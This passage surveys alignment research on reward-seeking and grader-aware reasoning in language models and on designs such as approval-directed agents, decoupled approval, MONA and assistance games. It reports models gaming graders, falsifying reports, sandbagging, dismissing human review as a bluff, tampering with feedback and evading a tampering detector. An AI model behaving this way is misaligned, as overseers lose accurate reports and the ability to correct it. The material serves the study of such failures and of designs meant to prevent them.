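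The researchers think that models increasingly recognize the stated conflict as a test. In one example, a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. In another, it sided with users because it thought graders would reward this. A model that sides with users to earn credit is still tracking an evaluator, but the test would count it as loyal to users.

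Models also often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt told them to think about those preferences. The late snapshot was generally less reliable at following instructions in the prompt, and moving the conflict to a different part of the prompt changed the size of the gap. The researchers conclude that such prompts can reveal reward-seeking but can't show whether it has increased. That conclusion depends partly on trusting the document method, which gave the answer they expected.

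Planting beliefs avoids the suspicious prompt, though a model might still doubt the beliefs. The researchers scanned about 80,000 outputs for such doubts and checked the most suspicious ones by hand. They found one in which a model wondered whether what it had learned about graders was a red herring. The scan could find only doubts that the models wrote down.

### Reasoning about graders

Models often write out their reasoning before answering, and they sometimes reason about the grader. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this *metagaming*, a term borrowed from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. The paper defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model might consider whether its score depends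 on certain keywords, or decide that it can lie and then consider whether there is a hidden check.

They used a language model to read o3's reasoning as it went through the same kind of training, before any safety training. Metagaming increased on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. Remarks recognizing that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests, although o3 hadn't trained on such tests, and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. o3 also searched the task's files more often for a supposed grader.

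Two further results suggest that this wasn't a side effect of longer reasoning. In the test about falsifying reports, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. In another test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training in this version, but not when a low score would block deployment. The model was apparently responding to the incentive and not only to the word "evaluation".

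Metagaming was nearly absent on very simple programming problems and one-off requests for AI research ideas. It was also rare in a test where the user explicitly permits alarming-looking actions, such as changing security settings. Only one of about 100 versions of that test produced much metagaming, a request for a convincing phishing email for a training course. But requests to fix the bugs in a codebase produced plenty of speculation about what hidden tests would check. The research team's informal explanation is that a model metagames where doing so would have been rewarded during capability training, whereas clear instructions and permission leave it nothing to guess.

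Metagaming is such a broad category that a rising rate can be hard to interpret. It includes a model working out whether a monitor would catch it lying, but also a model asking what the tests will check, as a careful programmer reasonably would. Schoen and Nitishinskaya defend the broad category by arguing that narrower ones didn't fit what they saw. The models used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably and went back and forth about which they were in. A model that behaves well only because it expects a monitor to catch it otherwise is a problem in evaluation, training, and ordinary use. When the researchers tried to shift the model's internal activity between the ideas of "evaluation" and "deployment", its behavior sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, which they take as evidence that this wasn't the distinction the model was making.

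This is a good argument against asking only whether a model knows it is being tested. But it doesn't show that metagaming measures bad behavior, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming causes no harm in itself. In one test, metagaming became more common during training, while the rate of misbehavior fluctuated and ended about where it began.

They also compared a late snapshot from capability training with the o3 that OpenAI released, which had been through safety training:

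| Test | Metagaming, late snapshot | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehavior, late snapshot | Misbehavior, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task, with a temptation to claim success | 62.1% | 58.3% | not stated | not stated |
| Questions with a reason to do badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Reports with a reason to falsify them | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

On the falsified reports, the released model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. The contrastive method could help because it doesn't depend on what the model writes, but Højmark and colleagues applied it to o3 only before safety training.

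The reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's manual review confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable, and neither includes reasoning that the models didn't write out.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes two Anthropic reports that such unwritten reasoning exists. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal patterns that distinguished tasks with easily exploited rewards from other tasks. Suppressing the model's representation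 of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. Only this suppression result shows that thinking about the grader affected what a model did.

### A note that promises reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an attempt to build a minimal test for reasoning about reward, which the researchers had noticed in o3. They ask the model for a number, and a stray note in the prompt hints, contrary to the instructions, that odd numbers earn reward. The late snapshot of o3 followed the note more often than the early snapshot or the released model did, under every wording they tried.

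The model ignored the hint when the note described a cost or a loss instead of a reward, which suggests that it wasn't following just any conspicuous hint. Over training, it increasingly followed notes about a "score" or a "grade". The late snapshot even decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is hard to read, and acted on it. It still sometimes followed the note when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted, or when it was warned that humans would review its reasoning. In one case it concluded that the warning was a bluff because there would be too much data for anyone to review.

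The test shows models becoming more willing to put an apparent grader ahead of the user, but as with other tests in the prompt, a model may misunderstand and take a stray note as part of the puzzle. The planted documents are better evidence in this respect because they state outright that users or leadership want the opposite of what the grader wants.

### A model built to exploit its evaluator

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on planted documents about supposed biases in *reward models*, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those biases. The model also exploited the few they had held back, which it had encountered only in the documents.

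Training had never rewarded the model for exploiting the held-back biases, so a set of separate habits could not have produced this result. The model had learned something closer to a general rule of doing what reward models rate highly, and it applied the rule to new information. Turner's account of training as the reinforcement of past behavior is consistent with this if the reinforced behavior is itself the use of beliefs about reward models. But the result shows that even if a model learns only what training rewarded, what it learns may not be a narrow habit.

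Marks and colleagues deliberately built the model this way by supplying the beliefs and then rewarding it for acting on them. Their experiment shows that such a model is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The o3 experiments are more informative about that because OpenAI wasn't trying to make o3 follow its graders, though the researchers had to plant the beliefs to reveal the tendency.

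### Whether any of these models wants approval

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can think about its grader without following it. It may work out what the grader wants and then do something else because it cares more about the user. Their measure shows whether beliefs about the grader change what the model does, which counting such reasoning would not. But they designed it to cover both models that value approval for itself and models that use approval to protect some other goal, so the promise-breaking snapshot could be either.

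A commenter on the toy environment argued that a model that hacks by following the note is probably interested only in the reward for that episode, because a model with secret long-term plans would be foolish to reveal its misalignment for a trivial reward. One of the environment's creators disagreed, arguing that after capability training alone, the model has had little reason to learn that looking untrustworthy has bad consequences. It may also expect, correctly, that developers won't undertake expensive retraining over a number game. And it often seems to reason that it won't be caught, or that the developers secretly want the hack.

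The commenter's point is reasonable for a careful schemer that understands its situation, but the reply shows how much it depends on what the model expects to lose by hacking. The creator doesn't believe this model was pursuing a long-term plan, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks, but he claims the evidence from its reasoning can't rule out such a plan.

Offering the model a reward that wouldn't serve any longer-term aim should in principle settle the question, but with o3 this test has the same problem as the simpler one. Almost any question about reward sets off long chains of reasoning about what the questioner wants the model to think, and this reasoning supports nearly any interpretation. The paper therefore recommends research on methods for telling the motives apart and on safeguards that would work even if nobody can tell them apart.

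## Agents that act on an idealized overseer's approval

Reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to what it believed its graders wanted. Paul Christiano has proposed an agent that follows approval by design, but the approval is hypothetical. He describes it in *Approval directed agents* (2014) with a person called Hugh, who is the overseer, and an AI called Arthur, which chooses each action in two steps:

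1. It estimates the rating that Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length.
2. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself, so one person could oversee many copies of Arthur. In the easiest case, Christiano imagines Arthur consulting a question-answering system. For each action, the system estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how highly Hugh would rate it if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

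### Hugh's judgment today and his rating tomorrow

Suppose Arthur has failed to fix the broken program. Tomorrow Hugh will read the crash log and rate Arthur's work. The ratings below are invented.

| Action | Rating Hugh will give tomorrow | Rating Hugh would give now, if he understood the action and thought it over |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the failure | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Claim success | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claim success and delete the crash from the log | 0.9 | 0.0 |

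An AI that acts to get a good rating tomorrow will delete the crash from its log, because a clean log makes Hugh believe the report. Arthur, which chooses actions Hugh would approve of, will admit the failure, because Hugh would hate the idea of an assistant that doctors his logs.

We can write $V_h(a)$ for the rating that Hugh gives to action $a$ when he is in state $h$, which covers both his opinions and his information. Let $h_0$ be a well-informed Hugh before Arthur acts, and $h_a$ the Hugh who exists after action $a$. The two agents then choose

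$$\text{rating-seeker: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[V_{h_a}(a)] \qquad\quad \text{Arthur: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[V_{h_0}(a)]$$

The rating-seeker can raise its score by changing Hugh, since $h_a$ depends on its action, but Arthur can't, because $h_0$ is the same for every action.

This removes the reward for manipulating Hugh's mind or his evidence, but not the reward for exploiting mistakes he would make anyway. If $h_0$ were a version of Hugh who knew only what the report told him, he would rate a plain claim of success highly, so Arthur would make one. Christiano relies on Hugh's long, well-informed consideration to prevent that.

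Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, places the idea in a sequence in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). Ordinary reinforcement learners predict their reward and act to maximize it, which gives them an incentive to take control of its source. Demski calls this the easy problem of *wireheading*. Consider a cleaning robot with a utility function that counts clean rooms. If the robot acts to maximize the function's future output, it can do so by rewriting the function. If it instead judges every plan by its current function, a plan to rewrite the function scores badly because it cleans no rooms. Demski calls agents that judge plans this way *observation-utility agents*.

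Judging plans by the agent's current utility function doesn't prevent wireheading when that function is "how much the human likes the plan", because the agent can change the human too. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. Approval-directed agents address it by also using the human's current judgment. Arthur, the agent, judges a plan to brainwash Hugh, the overseer, by the opinion of the Hugh who hasn't been brainwashed. Demski notes that this creates two new problems. Arthur needs a learned model of Hugh's judgment, which someone has to trust, and he must compete with systems that plan ahead for themselves.

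### What Christiano claims for the design

Christiano accepts that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of Arthur's decisions, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. A chess program built this way would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano suggests several ways to raise the limit. The hypothetical Hugh can have days to think, powerful computers and many assistants. He can rate small decisions, such as which line of play to explore next, in far more detail than would be feasible in practice. Arthur can also help oversee its successor.

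Christiano also claims that the design fails gracefully. If the overseer felt apathetic and rated actions superficially, the agent would merely act half-heartedly, and someone would soon notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error and resist correction.

The example of the broken program suggests that failure could be less graceful than this. If Hugh skims reports, he prefers good news, so an Arthur that predicts him accurately will claim success. Arthur has no plan to deceive anyone, but the user still believes the program works, and Hugh will be slow to find out that it doesn't. Christiano allows for an exception when Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake, but here Hugh would approve of them by accident.

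Hugh can also mislead Arthur if his ratings show which action is best but not how bad the others are. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while believing that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would rate driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, the expected rating falls to about −9, and Arthur takes the long way round.

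Christiano's boldest claim is that Arthur can choose its internal steps, as well as its actions, by Hugh's approval. Otherwise, Arthur would have to decide which calculations to perform to predict Hugh, and if it picked them to achieve the best prediction, it would have goals after all. Suppose Hugh wrongly rates some actions highly because he doesn't understand them. An agent that only maximizes his rating might find those actions and take them. But Hugh would rate the step "look for something Hugh will misjudge" badly, so an internally approval-directed Arthur wouldn't take it.

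The same applies to the lowest-level steps only in a loose sense. A computer moves data between registers because that is its next instruction, and Christiano agrees that asking Hugh about each move would never end. He expects Arthur to rely on simple habits at that level, chosen because they tend to lead to approved results. One reader objected that internal approval only moves Hugh's errors one level down, since he can also misjudge a step in Arthur's reasoning.

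In a follow-up, *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), Christiano distinguishes two standards for internal decisions. Arthur can make every internal decision to raise $V(a)$, the rating of its final action, or each internal decision $i$ can have its own rating $V_i$, which reflects what Hugh thinks of that step. Christiano prefers separate ratings, but warns that a training method with too crude a link between $V_i$ and $V$ may end up using only the final rating. It would then lose the protection against exploiting Hugh's errors, which depends on rating the steps. A feedback update that gives one score to a whole output, as in basic RLHF, adjusts every internal step according to that score.

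Christiano also conceded in 2014 that some ways of building AI probably can't produce approval-directed agents. If developers treat candidate agents as black boxes and keep the ones that behave well, they have little data on approval and no control over how the agents work inside. The selected agent may also maximize Hugh's reported approval in the test cases but do something else in other cases. He noted that this last problem affects any goal instilled this way. He later changed his mind and wrote that powerful black-box search or gradient descent could probably produce such agents, and he made it a priority to work out how or to find out exactly what stands in the way.

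His earlier reasoning about the problem with training on scores still applies. A rating-seeker, an assistant that wants to spread copies of itself, and Arthur would all score well whenever Hugh's rating matches his considered judgment. So the rule specifies what a good agent would compute, but not how to produce one. The two best-developed training methods based on it aim only to stop training from rewarding certain kinds of manipulation.

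### Rating an action that the agent didn't take

In ordinary training, an action that interferes with the scoring can raise its own score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link as follows:

1. At each step, the policy independently draws two actions, one to take and one to ask about.
2. The agent takes the first action in the world.
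3. The overseer rates the second, called the *query*, for its long-term value.
4. The update makes the query more or less likely, depending on its rating. The action taken gets no credit.

Suppose an agent can either help, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. With ordinary scoring, tampering gets 10 and helping gets 1. With decoupling, if the agent tampers with probability $p$, queries about helping get $1 + 10p$ on average and queries about tampering get $10p$. Helping stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers, because tampering raises the average rating of both queries equally.

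Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients in general. If the corruption adds the same amount $c$ to every query, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(V(k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)] = \mathbb{E}\,[V(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)]$$

where $k$ is the query. The last factor is always zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. So the corruption cancels out.

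They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
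| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. Most of the improvement came from training the agent on approval of one action at a time, without decoupling. Such an agent gains nothing by walking to the blocks to push them later, and it tampered only when it came across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further. With policy gradients, tampering fell to the level of an agent that had no reason to tamper.

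The detector is a small example of how fixing an evaluator can just change the way an agent games it. It caught every episode with tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to shift each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues state that decoupling depends on two assumptions. The first is that the overseer's approval is accurate. In their experiment, approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test the effect of an overseer's errors of judgment. The second is that tampering affects every query equally, which they consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. An action may raise the ratings only of similar actions. For example, an assistant's flattery may make a user rate flattery more highly.

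In the two-action example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering. Those queries get $10p$ on average, while queries about helping get 1, so training discourages tampering when $p$ is below 10% and encourages it when $p$ is above 10%. This fits the authors' guess that decoupling may still work if such actions are rare enough. It also illustrates Christiano's remark about a version of Arthur that learns from ratings Hugh enters afterwards. This Arthur's forecast of Hugh depends on its forecast of itself, so if it expects to corrupt Hugh, it could come to expect his approval for doing so.

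The overseer has a harder job too, since Hugh must judge actions whose results he never sees.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take up the other half of the idea, training on one step at a time. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In a task with several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows. MONA credits it only with the reward for that step:

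$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r_i = r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is any immediate reward, and $r_i^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look promising to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the program then earns 0.5 against the thorough tests and 1 against the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it credits the trivial tests with 1.9 and the thorough ones with 1.4. MONA credits both with 0.9, so it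 gives the model no reason to prefer trivial tests. In the actual experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write simple tests and hacky programs. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough held-out tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. An English applicant's finances sounded worse than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell sharply, but the MONA model's did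 not.

A third experiment used a simple grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyzes the released data, in which ordinary training produced the cheat in 91.5% of cases. MONA produced it in none and produced the intended behavior in 99.9%.

These are strong results for settings the researchers designed to provoke multi-step cheating. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards, but still has one to control its current approval, for example by making a rater think an action will turn out well. They also acknowledge that MONA does not help with cheating that takes only one step, such as sycophancy. The false success report is a single step, so if the evaluator believes it, MONA rewards it just as ordinary training does.

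The MONA team has pointed out that the method resembles RLHF as developers usually apply it to chatbots, where raters score one response at a time. Much of the harm in the earlier experiments with human raters, such as wrong answers that became more convincing, is therefore not the kind MONA was meant to prevent.

The approval must also not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring the rewritten loan application by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the approval. The trained model soon learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. The same could happen if the overseer relied on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden signal and predict a good result, and the overseer would approve without knowing why.

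Farquhar and colleagues prefer evaluation by foresight, with scalable oversight to help judge single steps. This conflicts with the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, in which the evaluator rates advice after seeing its simulated consequences. Hindsight removes the reward for overly optimistic advice, but it also rewards an agent for influencing whatever the simulation measures. Developers who worry more about current sycophancy than about long-term scheming by future agents could reasonably choose hindsight.

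Removing an incentive from training doesn't determine the model's goals. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with an instilled character might cheat over multiple steps in ways that training never encouraged.

### Who stands in for Hugh

A real Hugh can't rate every step, so each version needs a learned substitute. Heath tried this in the camera world by training two classifiers, one to predict the intended behavior and one to predict cheating, and using the difference between their outputs as approval. Heath's best version never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so we can't tell from this result whether more thorough training would lead the agent to find the classifiers' mistakes.

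Alex Turner objects to any agent that aims to make a grader's output high, including approval-directed agents, because he expects a capable one to find plans that fool the grader. Suppose training has repeatedly reinforced one AI for getting diamonds, and another for making a diamond-grader produce high numbers. The second will have learned a lot about the grader, and will readily come up with plans such as studying the grader's code. The first may stumble on a plan that fools its own judgment of diamonds, but its training has not taught it to look for one.

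Rohin Shah disagreed. He argued that both AIs choose plans because some internal evaluation rates them highly, and that a grader that considers the whole plan could give a low score to plans that would trick it, so the important question is how often it fails to notice the trick. He also asked Turner why, if the history of reinforcement makes the difference, training would instill exactly the right value instead of a similar but wrong one. A child meant to value hard work might come to value difficulty itself, and enroll in harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

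Shah is right that Turner's argument doesn't show how to get an AI that cares about diamonds. But Turner identifies a weakness in the simplest version of Arthur, which loops over all possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted rating. This is best-of-$n$ sampling against a learned judge, which Gao and colleagues found first improves true quality and then reduces it as $n$ grows. Suppose 10 actions in a million get a perfect rating from the substitute by exploiting its errors, and every honest action rates lower. A search through all million is certain to pick one of the 10, while a search through 100 random candidates has about a 0.1% chance of including one.

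Christiano's answer is to apply approval to the internal steps of Arthur, the agent, which would stop him from searching for mistakes by Hugh, the overseer. A blind search could still find those mistakes by accident. Christiano also concedes that if a person does the rating, optimized actions might distort that person's judgment just by being seen, and that some researchers consider this a fatal problem.

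The learned substitute could also learn the wrong target from the start, like the reporter that repeats what people would believe. Demski's example is an AI that learns about bridges from labeled examples and takes "a bridge" to mean whatever people labeled as one. A model of Hugh could go wrong in the same way, because the data contain the ratings he entered, not the ones he would have reached after long thought.

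### What Hugh doesn't know

Christiano argues that Hugh, the overseer, only needs to know what Arthur, the agent, knows, not whether an action is truly best. This is his reply to the objection that an overseer who can't tell whether a plan is good can't guide an agent that can. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. For Arthur to choose well, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence and at least as much time to think. This requires far less than judging the whole future of the world, but a good enough evaluator had to meet the same requirement. The requirement grows with Arthur's knowledge, and Christiano hopes to meet it by giving Hugh AI assistants, as in amplification.

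Steven Byrnes doubts that this will work for an AI that is inventing things. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he imagines an AI wondering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A model of the present supervisor can't rate that plan, because the supervisor has no idea what it means. ("IDA" is iterated distillation and amplification, the family of methods that Christiano developed to build such agents.)

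MONA has the same limit. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, since no human overseer would have approved of it. They accept this limit to avoid training agents that learn harmful plans nobody understands, but they don't recommend MONA for present systems.

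Christiano warns that if the hypothetical Hugh thought for long enough, he might change priorities or decide that he was living in a simulation. Christiano therefore prefers to give him a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, which brings the limit on Hugh's judgment back down toward what an ordinary person can work out in that time.

### Pride in being honest

Byrnes rejects Christiano's methods but thinks the idea behind them may be sound, because people sometimes work this way. He describes a man called Alex who takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires Hugh, who values it. Alex would love Hugh's approval but wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he was honest. Although the trick might well impress the real Hugh later, it appalls the Hugh whom Alex imagines while planning it.

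In Byrnes's account, an innate reward in the brain makes Alex feel good when he thinks of himself as honest. The imagined Hugh thus has the role that the approval-directed design calls for, judging plans before Alex acts on them. Hugh's judgment influences Alex's decisions, though other considerations may outweigh it. Byrnes concludes that this arrangement is compatible with powerful general intelligence, since people have both.

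One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. Byrnes himself notes that Alex responds to what he believes about Hugh, who may not care about honesty at all. The first reader also suspected that people share the knowledge limit, and that brilliant people choose mathematics over philosophy partly because others can check their work. A second reader suggested that Alex may avoid the trick because Hugh would turn against him if he found out, which would make Alex's honesty strategic. This second reader also worried that an AI might take pride in the approval of other AIs, whose values could drift together.

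Byrnes answered that his argument doesn't need most people to behave like Alex. Some people keep to their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or that the people they love would despise them for it. One such case is enough to show that a brain can do it. This is a fair reply to the charge that Alex is only being strategic, but not to the worry about drift.

The analogy also leaves out how to train an AI to be like Alex. Alex's reward responds to a thought, before he has done anything Hugh could rate, whereas the evaluators in most feedback training score only a model's outputs. Byrnes has no plan for building such an AI, and he says he doesn't know whether the analogy points to a complete path to safe AI.

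## Treating feedback as evidence of what people want

Christiano's Arthur takes the action that his overseer would rate highest. Another kind of agent would aim at what the person wants, and would treat ratings, like everything else the person says and does, as evidence of it. Praise won by flattery is poor evidence, so an agent that understood this would have little reason to seek it.

### The assistance game

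Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formal model that researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A person and an assistant act in the same world. The game consists of:

- a set of states $s$ that the world can be in, and a rule for how actions change the state
- a set of actions for each player
- a set of possible goals $g$, one of which is the person's actual goal, which only the person can see
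- a payoff $u(s, a_P, a_A; g)$ that depends on the state, the person's action, the assistant's action and the goal, and that both players receive
- starting probabilities for the first state and the goal, which both players know
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later payoffs count for less

Both players try to make the same quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, u(s_t, a_{P,t}, a_{A,t}; g)\right]$$

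Praise doesn't appear in the payoff, so it matters only as evidence about $g$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players lose nothing if the assistant bases its choices only on the current state and its current beliefs about the goal, and the person bases theirs only on those and the goal itself. The assistant also doesn't take on the person's desires. If the person wants coffee in the morning, the assistant should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

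Since the person and the assistant share the payoff, the person can gain by teaching the assistant what they want. In one of their examples, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $g$ and a staple $1-g$, with $g$ between 0 and 1. Suppose $g$ is 0.52 and the assistant begins by thinking all values equally likely. A person who ignores the assistant makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The assistant concludes that the person prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their two items are worth 0.04 less, but an assistant that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50.

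*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the standard way to infer goals from behavior, assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. An assistant that assumed this could misread a hint.

### Why flattery stops paying

Suppose a rater reads a draft that the assistant wrote. The draft is good with probability 0.5. The rater praises 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, praise raises the probability that the draft is good to

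$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

Suppose the assistant flatters the rater before handing over the draft, and the rater then praises 95% of good drafts and 90% of bad ones. Praise would raise the probability that the draft is good only from 0.5 to $0.475/0.925$, or about 0.51.

| | Without flattery | With flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of praise | 60% | 92.5% |
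| Probability that a praised draft is good | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Probability that a criticized draft is good | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| Average payoff from sending out only praised drafts | 0.30 | 0.025 |

An assistant that maximizes praise will flatter, because flattery raises the chance of praise from 60% to 92.5%. An assistant that treats praise as evidence gains nothing by flattering. Its average estimate of the draft is 0.5 either way, since $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.125$ and $0.925 \times 0.514 + 0.075 \times 0.333$ both come to 0.5, and it loses information it could have used. If sending out a good draft is worth 1, sending out a bad one −1, and holding a draft back 0, as the last row of the table assumes, flattery destroys more than nine-tenths of the value of asking.

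The calculation relies on the assistant knowing what flattery does to raters. Suppose it still believes that raters praise 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones, even when it flatters them, but allows that flattery might improve the draft. If raters then praise 92.5% of the drafts it delivers with flattery, that is more than it would expect even if every draft were good. It will conclude that flattery makes drafts good, and it will flatter as much as an assistant that wants praise.

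### What behavior can't reveal

The assistant could try to learn how raters err by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that watching can't be enough, even for an assistant that already predicts the person's behavior perfectly. They explain behavior by two things, a set of preferences and a *planner*, which is whatever turns those preferences into actions, biases included. For any behavior and any preferences at all, some planner connects the two. Three absurd explanations fit everything a person does:

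- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always chooses as badly as possible.

Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help here. A short program can build each of the absurd explanations from a description of the behavior, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the preferences and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. For example, a rater who wants good drafts and sometimes praises bad ones behaves just like a rater who wants bad drafts and usually praises good ones by mistake. Praise raises the probability that the rater got what they want from 0.5 to 0.75 under the first description, and lowers it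 to 0.25 under the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because a good account of a person's biases has to include many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they didn't get from observing behavior. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an assistant infer the rest from data. So the theorem rules out only inference without assumptions. A language model may absorb many of these assumptions from text in which people explain one another's mistakes. But it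 would have to assume those explanations are broadly correct, which is itself a normative assumption.

Even perfectly rational behavior can leave doubt about what a user wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what an assistant can infer when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose a user who wants a working program always accepts a sound edit, and a user who doesn't care accepts it half the time. If the assistant starts out thinking the two equally likely, one acceptance raises the probability that this user cares to only 2/3, even if neither kind of user ever makes a mistake. More observations would help here, but not if both kinds of user always accepted sound edits.

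### Letting a person say no

Uncertainty about the goal gives an assistant a reason to accept correction, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In this game the assistant has an action in mind whose value to the person, $U$, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always allows actions that help and blocks those that harm, proposing is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the better of the two is

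$$\min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

which is positive whenever the assistant thinks that the action could turn out either way.

In the broken program example, suppose an edit is worth 10 if it is harmless and −20 if it corrupts the user's data, and the assistant is 80% sure that it is harmless. Making the edit immediately is worth $8 - 4 = 4$ on average. Proposing it to a user who never makes mistakes is worth 8 on average, because the user blocks the edit if it is harmful.

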